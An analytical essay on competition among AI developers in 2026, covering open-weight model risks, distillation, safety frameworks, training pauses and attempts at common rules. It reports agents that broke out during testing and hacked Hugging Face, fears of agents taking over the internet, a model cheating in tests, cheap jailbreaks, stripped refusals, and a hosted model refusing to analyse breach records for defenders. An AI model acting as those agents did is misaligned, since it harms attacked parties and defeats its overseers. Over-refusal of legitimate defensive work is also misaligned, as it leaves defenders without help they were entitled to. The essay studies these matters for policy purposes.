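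Suppose a new ability lets attackers do $10 million of damage a month until defenders have fixed the weaknesses it exposes, which takes nine months. If both sides get the ability at the same time, the damage comes to $90 million. If defenders get it six months earlier and start at once, the damage falls to $30 million, and with a three-month lead it falls to $60 million. If they don't start until the attacks begin, the damage comes later but still totals $90 million, so the lead that safeguards provide helps only if defenders use it.

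Defenders used some of their lead in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and at first gave it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. According to Fasano and colleagues, these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues say is also strong at building complete attacks without human help.

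Finding a security flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and until then the fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how cheaply the open model GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay. Mozilla publishes the code for some Firefox security fixes before it sends the update to users. The model identified the flaws from these fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

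Repairs were still under way after GLM-5.3 came out. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes so many disclosures of critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert's best guess is that more people and money are going into repairs, and he expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. His account suggests that the lead was useful but too short to finish the repairs.

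Falling costs weaken the argument from delay. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best AI from a year or less before. An ability may therefore reach well-funded criminals first and amateurs with a home computer some months later, which would give defenders a little longer to prepare for the amateurs.

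Cheaper training also increases the number of developers who could end the delay. Suppose each developer able to build and publish a model with a dangerous ability has an independent 20% chance of doing so within six months. The chance that at least one does is 36% with two such developers and 89% with ten, however careful the other companies are.

Delaying an ability's release in open models helps least against harms that nobody can patch. An update can fix a browser everywhere within weeks, but nothing comparable protects people against a new virus. Suppose an ability adds a 2% chance of a catastrophic biological attack each year that it is freely available. Over ten years, the total risk is about 18%. Keeping the ability out of open models for the first six months lowers that only to about 17.5%.

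The delay would help more if governments used it to strengthen defences. Wallace and colleagues call for broader investment in technology that makes society more resilient to biological threats. But such defences could take years to build, and the measured lags are only months. For biology, keeping dangerous knowledge out of open models permanently is therefore more important. Filtering looks promising for this, provided every developer of a capable open model does it.

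### How copying shortens the delay

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The new model can gain some of the strong model's skill for much less than the strong model cost to develop.

When someone trains a model to copy another model's abilities, the safeguards don't come with them. Filters and monitoring stay on the original developer's servers. Refusals carry over only if the copier leaves them in the training data, and a copier who wants a more capable model has little reason to keep them. If the copier then publishes the new model's weights, anyone can use an ability that the original developer had guarded.

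According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, Alibaba and Zhipu both tried to copy Claude's abilities. Both companies also publish open models. Fable's safeguards spoiled the answers Zhipu wanted, but Zhipu could turn to less protected models. Safeguards against misuse can therefore slow copying too, but only as much as the safeguards on the least protected good model do.

Alibaba's thousands of fake accounts are evidence that it tried hard, but they don't show how much its models improved. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress copying by competitors. Still, even a small effect would matter. In the example where attackers do $10 million of damage a month, shortening the defenders' lead from six months to four raises the damage from $30 million to $50 million. Distillation also complicates the case for a careful company staying in front, because less careful followers can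 use each better model it sells to improve their own models further.

### The case for openness

Much of the evidence about open models exists because researchers could download them. Hossain and colleagues needed the weights to alter 21 models, and Ament and colleagues needed them to test GLM-5.3 as freely as they did. Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research.

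Openness also gives people power that would otherwise belong to a few companies. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa use a small model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava plants where there is no signal. A Swiss public consortium has released a national model with its data and training code.

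Customers of a closed model depend on decisions they can't influence, as Fable 5's users found when Anthropic withdrew it in June 2026. Nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded, which makes open models dependable for a hospital or a small country but also dangerous when criminals use them.

Some of these benefits don't require publishing the most dangerous models. A cassava model can't be used to attack a browser, and selected researchers could study a powerful model under controlled access. But the company or government choosing the researchers might exclude its critics, and controlled access would do little for people who want independence from large companies. Openness might even slow the race, because the labs in Gan's model would lose their reason to hurry if they published every discovery immediately.

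Open models can help defenders too, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of open models, describes the incident in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. Hugging Face's staff asked a commercially hosted model to analyze records of the attack, but it refused on safety grounds. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines, so they didn't have to send stolen passwords and other sensitive data to another company.

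A closed developer could avoid such refusals by vetting defenders in advance and relaxing its filters for them, as Anthropic does for some customers. But many organisations won't think of applying until they are under attack, and some can't share their data with anyone. Ng concludes that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". The Hugging Face case supports the narrower claim that defenders need at least one capable model they control. It doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, especially since the next GLM model could break into Firefox.

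### Whose interests the warnings serve

Ng accuses closed developers of stoking fear to get regulations that would hobble their open competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that large American labs are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese open models erode their commercial advantage. Closed developers do have this motive, since open models can be much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with the open model GLM-5.2.

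The best reply is that people with nothing to sell have reached the same main findings. AISI, a government body, says that refusals in open models are often easy to reverse and that releasing these models creates an irreversible risk of misuse. University researchers worked on *TamperBench*, and O'Brien and colleagues came from AISI, Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models itself. Companies that favour openness have interests too. Zhipu wants customers, and Hugging Face's business is hosting open models.

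Anthropic's claims deserve more caution where it is the only source, as with the bypass rates it measured for GLM-5.3 and its account of distillation. Self-interest is also a stronger reason to doubt the companies' policy proposals than their measurements. Evidence that people can strip a model's safeguards doesn't show that a ban would do more good than harm, and a company that would profit from the ban is poorly placed to judge whether it would.

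## What developers did with their safety rules as rivals advanced

A company can show that its warnings are sincere by making sacrifices itself. Amodei argues that leading on safety in this way also changes what rivals do, by putting pressure on them to match it.

### How a race to the top should work

According to Amodei, a careful company first shows by example that a precaution is practical, and publishes its methods so that others can use them. People then reward the company. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

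Competition for researchers could encourage precautions where ordinary market pressure fails. Customers will pay little for a safeguard that protects only strangers, but a researcher with several job offers may care a great deal about strangers. But candidates can reward only the precautions they know about, and a rival can offer them more money. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also worries that some candidates may cite a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

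Amodei admits that while the leading company can do the most to raise others' standards, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place, since Anthropic's rivals respond by racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If copied precautions cut the risk of disaster by a quarter and the faster race raised it by a third, the two effects would cancel out.

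Amodei's stories about recruits come from someone with a stake in the answer. Companies' written safety rules, and what the companies did when those rules became burdensome, are better evidence.

### Safety frameworks spread quickly

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) published its own, the Preparedness Framework, three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges the influence of competitors. In its footnotes, OpenAI says that its new reports on models' abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework informed the criteria it uses to choose which risks to track.

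Rivals may have had other reasons to publish frameworks. OpenAI may have started writing its framework before it saw Anthropic's, since three months is a short time to write one. Governments were also asking for frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish theirs.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it when a model proves dangerous enough that the rules require the company to delay it. The spread of frameworks is therefore good evidence that companies copy one another's documents, but weak evidence that they will follow one another in delaying dangerous models.

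Frameworks may have done more good by influencing legislators. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's and New York's AI safety laws and the European Union's AI Act. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI 2026). A practice that Anthropic began by choice had become partly compulsory for its competitors, including any that would not have adopted it voluntarily.

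### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to the organisations in Project Glasswing, because the model was so much better at hacking than its predecessors. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

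Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales before releasing Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stricter safeguards, on 9 June. The net loss is hard to estimate because Anthropic could still use the restricted model internally, and the restriction drew attention to how capable that model was.

Fortune (2026) reports that the US government later forced OpenAI to split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers, after officials found abilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. Zhipu instead published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is also strong at hacking, four months after Anthropic's announcement. So this case gives little support to the idea that rivals voluntarily follow a good example.

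### Rules that depend on rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their frameworks to take account of what competitors do.

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower (2023) | If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" (April 2025) |
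| Anthropic | "Pause the development and deployment process" if adequate safeguards aren't ready, in GovAI's summary (2023) | "Delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only while Anthropic is ahead of its competitors (February 2026) |

OpenAI's reason for allowing itself to loosen its safety rules is that a rival's release could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. This is partly reasonable, because refusing a request does little good if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed" before loosening anything. It would also have to announce that it was loosening its rules, judge that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

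That last condition could allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a great deal. In FAR.AI's tests, finding a universal jailbreak cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If Grok had the dangerous ability in question, OpenAI could let the cost of jailbreaking its own model fall to $100 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. It could also truthfully argue that attackers already had Grok. If every company had the same clause, they could all gradually weaken their safeguards towards the level of the least careful one.

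Critics found the 2025 framework vague in other ways. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged it clearly better than the first version but not much of a commitment, because it generally doesn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership can reject them or decide without the group, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. The Decoder noted that the new framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

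OpenAI has to make any use of the clause public, and the changes it announced in August 2026 made its rules stricter. The clause is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI might do under pressure than of what it has done.

Anthropic's revision went further by changing when the company would stop. Anthropic (2026) said version 3.0 would keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also cites competition, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and adds regular risk reports with outside review. An appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", contains the promise to delay.

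The change was less abrupt than it looks, since Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But a promise to stop matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. The new promise lapses once Anthropic loses its lead, which might happen soon, since Amodei himself says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

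Outsiders also can't count on any version of the policy lasting long, since Anthropic revised it four more times by July 2026. A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic's restraint would therefore have to judge the company's intentions as well as the policy's current text. Frequent revision doesn't mean the rules are getting weaker, and a company learning about a new technology ought to update them.

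Neither company gave up anything at the time by making these revisions, and each would lose less if a rival later overtook it. OpenAI adopted its clause ten months before Anthropic's revision. That doesn't prove Anthropic copied OpenAI, since both companies faced the same problem, but competition evidently leads companies to write exceptions to safety rules as well as the rules themselves.

### OpenAI stops a training run

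In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and for longer on its largest planned run. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused development for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might be at the "Critical" level for hacking.

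The breach probably prompted the pause, and OpenAI's 2025 safety framework may then have prolonged it. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards, which seems to match the second reason for the pause. But Kahn reports that the pause began in late July, and OpenAI dates its judgement about Astra to 7 August.

OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra where it met the new security requirements, and put much of the rest on hold. OpenAI also writes the standard for ending a halt, so it can decide for itself when it has done enough. Astra was on sale by 11 September, five weeks after the company judged that the model might be at the Critical level.

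OpenAI says the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. Experts told Forlini that investigating the breach had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power.

The pause also came at a bad time for OpenAI's business. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue had risen 18% to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. A company that is behind and losing money has strong reasons not to slow down, which makes the sacrifice more convincing. But Altman said new models would still arrive soon and the pause would affect later ones, so OpenAI put off most of the commercial cost.

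Some people online suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders couldn't rule this out, because a pause for safety looks the same to them as one for technical trouble. The breach makes the safety explanation more believable in this case.

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

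This is the closest recorded example of one leading company matching another's sacrifice. But Anthropic linked its pause to accidents involving its own models, which came to light in late July, before OpenAI had announced anything. Two companies that have similar accidents may take similar precautions without influencing each other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of separate decisions after something goes wrong.

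### The September calls to slow down

In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it within hours.

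In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its next generation. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

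Amodei thinks the slowdown that others proposed in 2023 made little sense then. The models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. Today's models show such behaviour. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

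His plan starts with independent evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic promised to accept whether or not others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government support because some kinds of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

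The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day of his essay, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. But the essay doesn't fully explain their agreement. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, had already reported that Altman was talking to OpenAI's staff about a voluntary pause that would be coordinated with rival companies.

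Agreeing in public that everyone should slow down is easy, and none of these leaders had to slow down first. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the situation a kind of prisoner's dilemma for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Investors add to the pressure. AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's essay. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years, and the leading developers will have to earn a profit on that investment. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public share offering. Anthropic went ahead with its own in November.

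### What Anthropic gave up in November

Less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced three concrete measures. It had delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

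The training delay differs from the summer's pauses because no accident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. A precaution taken before anything goes wrong is better evidence that a developer is responsible than one taken afterwards, when regulators and customers are already watching.

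It may do little to slow AI down, however. The AI Futures Project modelled how far such measures would postpone several milestones. Lifland gives these median estimates, which are very uncertain:

| Measure | What the model assumes | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Other research continues | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic keeps it up as AI development accelerates | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
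| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | It starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. Even so, a six-week delay would probably postpone danger by only a few days. The likely explanation is that Anthropic is delaying one training run while its researchers keep working. They can use what they learn in those six weeks to make the delayed model better than it would have been in November.

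If that is right, the delay also sets Anthropic back less than Amodei suggests when he calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. It might still do a lot of good, because better protection of the weights would outlast the six weeks. But that benefit would come from how Anthropic used the time, which outsiders can't yet judge.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have finished training a set of models and be moving its computing power to the next stage, as it would have anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were faking such a public promise, someone inside would probably expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving many researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

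The pause on releases may hurt a company more, because it has no fixed end and rivals can keep selling new models. It also prevents only some of the danger. It keeps criminals from using a model unless someone steals it, but it doesn't stop testing, which is when the accidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened. A company could also use an unreleased model to develop the next one faster. The 14-day wait addresses this last problem, but it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone.

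It is too early to know whether rivals will match these measures. A week before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

### Who decides when to stop

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders didn't understand how serious the risks had become.

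People who talk to a journalist about their fears may be more worried than their colleagues, so these interviews can't show how common such views are. But employees can see unreleased models and hear internal arguments, which outsiders can't. Their preferences are also supposed to drive the race to the top, so if they think their leaders would choose profit, the pressure they apply has not yet reassured them.

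An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned the delay to pretraining. The spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. There is evidence for both statements, but in the February revision Anthropic gave up a firmer promise to stop. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

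*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to leaving the decision with companies. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. In his view, the proposals in the September essay all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. For example, requiring every company to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs would cost its competitors more than it would cost Anthropic.

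The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy supports Karpf's point about revision. His point about self-interest is harder to test. A race to the top is supposed to make responsible conduct profitable, so a sincere company and a cynical one would both want rivals to adopt their practices. A better test is whether Anthropic supports rules that would hurt it. A compulsory waiting period for the most capable models would restrict the leading company first, so Amodei's support for one counts in his favour. However, a leader might also like a rule that makes it harder for rivals to overtake it.

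Karpf's argument is strongest on enforcement, because Anthropic can end its training delay, its pause on releases and its 14-day wait whenever it likes, and so can any company that copies them. Karpf wants regulators to enforce the law more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. By November, Amodei was asking for some of the same things. In his second essay, he proposes that the government be able to block dangerous training and releases, and that complying with AI laws should not protect a company from liability.

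## Unequal standards and attempts at common rules

Suppose four AI developers each have a 1% chance of causing a serious failure in a given year, and a fifth has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one failure is about 23%. If the four careful developers all halve their risk, that chance falls only to about 22%. If the fifth instead reduces its risk to 1%, that chance falls to about 5%.

These figures assume that the failures are independent, but the conclusion hardly depends on that. Even if they aren't, the starting total must be between 20% and 24%, and it can't exceed 5% once the fifth developer matches the rest.

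It matters much more whether the five developers' models are equally capable. Suppose the careless developer's models are weaker and its failures do a tenth of the damage. If a failure at a careful developer does 100 units of damage, the four careful developers together cause an expected 4 units a year and the careless one causes 2. Halving the careful developers' risk then removes 2 units, slightly more than the 1.9 removed by reforming the careless one. A leading company therefore has good reason to work on its own safety while its models are far ahead. But the best open-weight model was only about three months behind in December 2026, so a careless developer may not stay weak for long.

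### How far standards differ

Nobody knows any real developer's yearly chance of a serious failure. The best substitute is a comparison of what companies do about safety, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. The table gives the average scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0, and some of the grades.

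| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu (listed as Z.ai) | 0.88 (D-) | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D- | F | F |
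| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French, so careless development isn't confined to one country. Even the leading companies did badly on existential safety, which means keeping very powerful AI under control.

The grades depend on the experts' judgement, including how much weight each expert gave each indicator. A company that publishes more also gives reviewers more to credit. Good practices don't guarantee good results either. OpenAI came second based on evidence up to 3 June, but had its worst known accident the following month. Google came third, yet one of its models cheated most often in Gray Swan's tests. xAI is near the bottom in both comparisons, and its model was the cheapest to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. The large gap between the leaders and xAI is therefore more trustworthy than the order of the top three.

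The leaders' standards may also be falling towards those of the rest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Google DeepMind and Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

### What Grok allowed

In January 2026, xAI's looser rules harmed many people. Its model Grok answers posts on X, a social network with the same owner. Users replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in swimwear as well as more explicit ones, and the group couldn't tell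 how many of the adults had consented.

OpenAI and Google had rules against such pictures. Users sometimes got around the rules, but neither company had connected an image generator this permissive to a social network. Their rules did not protect the women whose pictures Grok altered.

On 9 January, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures on the network to put real people in revealing clothes. Two days later, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, and on 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation. Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised pictures from Grok afterwards, even when they told it that the people in them hadn't consented.

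The authorities could act within weeks because the harm was public and they already had laws on sexual images and online platforms. They would find it much harder to respond this quickly to a company that did too little to monitor its internal models, because nobody outside the company would see the problem until something went wrong.

### Five attempts to raise the standard

Companies and governments have tried several ways of making careless developers more careful.

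| Measure | Whom it covers | What it checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Companies that invite them | Internal models and safety practices | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, with outside auditors and board oversight | None |
| US review order, June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Hacking ability, for up to 30 days before release | None |
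| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of very large models, with the main duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| European Union's AI Act | Anyone offering general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties for the most capable | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

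### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within an AI company with roughly an employee's access to its systems, staff and documents. Until recently, outside testers usually saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which nobody can judge from the model alone. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the record of the attack supports its argument, since OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

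Anthropic promised to accept such evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman responded by promising the same for OpenAI. This is better evidence of a race to the top than the summer's pauses, because OpenAI was directly answering a rival's pledge. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that although the assessors are credible, they have less access than Altman promised.

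The evaluators' independence also matters. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators to control what they publish and to have no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's evaluators include Accenture, a consultancy that also sells services based on Claude, so it would probably not meet the second condition. Anthropic's other evaluators, METR and SecureBio, are non-profits.

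GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising the alarm. Without such a procedure, giving outsiders access may achieve little. OpenAI's own staff noticed suspicious activity in June, but the test continued. An outsider who noticed the same thing would still have needed someone in charge to act on it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title, that letting evaluators in doesn't by itself show that a company is safe.

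Embedded evaluators also work only at companies that invite them. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft backed the idea in September, but in the example of five developers, most of the benefit depends on what happens at the most careless developer.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should have four layers of protection:

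- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

A board committee could help when warnings don't reach the people in charge or don't persuade them, as happened before the Hugging Face attack. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee in direct contact with the safety staff might have heard those warnings, though the board would still have had to overrule the executives.

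The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The accord doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese or European developer. Companies don't have to publish their audit results, so a rival or a customer may never learn that a company failed its audit.

The accord's effect on conduct is hard to isolate because OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to accept embedded evaluators before it was signed. Anthropic cited the accord in October, and OpenAI presented its November agreements with assessors as fulfilling it. The accord may have led OpenAI to keep part of its promise, or given the company an easier standard to meet than the one Altman had set.

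Gan doesn't expect the accord to slow the race, because a lab could still improve its chance of winning the prize by hurrying. In Gan's model, if audits made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their original speed. But the labs would raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. A voluntary speed limit wouldn't solve this, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Turning the accord's four layers into law wouldn't solve it either, unless the law also limited speed.

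The audits can still be useful. Even in Gan's model, most of the safety gain remains despite the faster race. Gan doesn't try to measure how well auditors would catch an ordinary accident, and a good auditor might have noticed the missing monitoring on OpenAI's hacking tests.

### Review before release

The US government had already begun examining models before their public release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials evaluate new models for national security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an order to create a voluntary system for the most advanced models. The government would use classified tests to identify models with dangerous hacking abilities, and trusted partners could use early access to strengthen their defences.

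Newsday (2026) reports that the order would give the government up to 30 days for its review, less than some in the industry had expected. Trump had postponed an earlier version because he feared it would weaken America's lead over China. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* explains that the order rules out any compulsory licence.

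A review before release could help defenders prepare for misuse. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents broke out during testing. It also gives the government discretion that it could abuse. Newsday quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who warned that officials might "weaponize" the policy against companies they were in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

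The government finished the detailed framework in August but kept it private, so outsiders can't easily assess how the system works. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs are unhappy about this. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and about thirty other organisations warned in a letter to Trump that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

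Government restrictions have had a clearer effect than the voluntary system. In June, the government used export controls to cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which the Center for American Progress calls unprecedented. This and the later restrictions on GPT-5.6 show that a government can quickly change what a company does, but they don't show that it will act at the right time.

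### California and Europe

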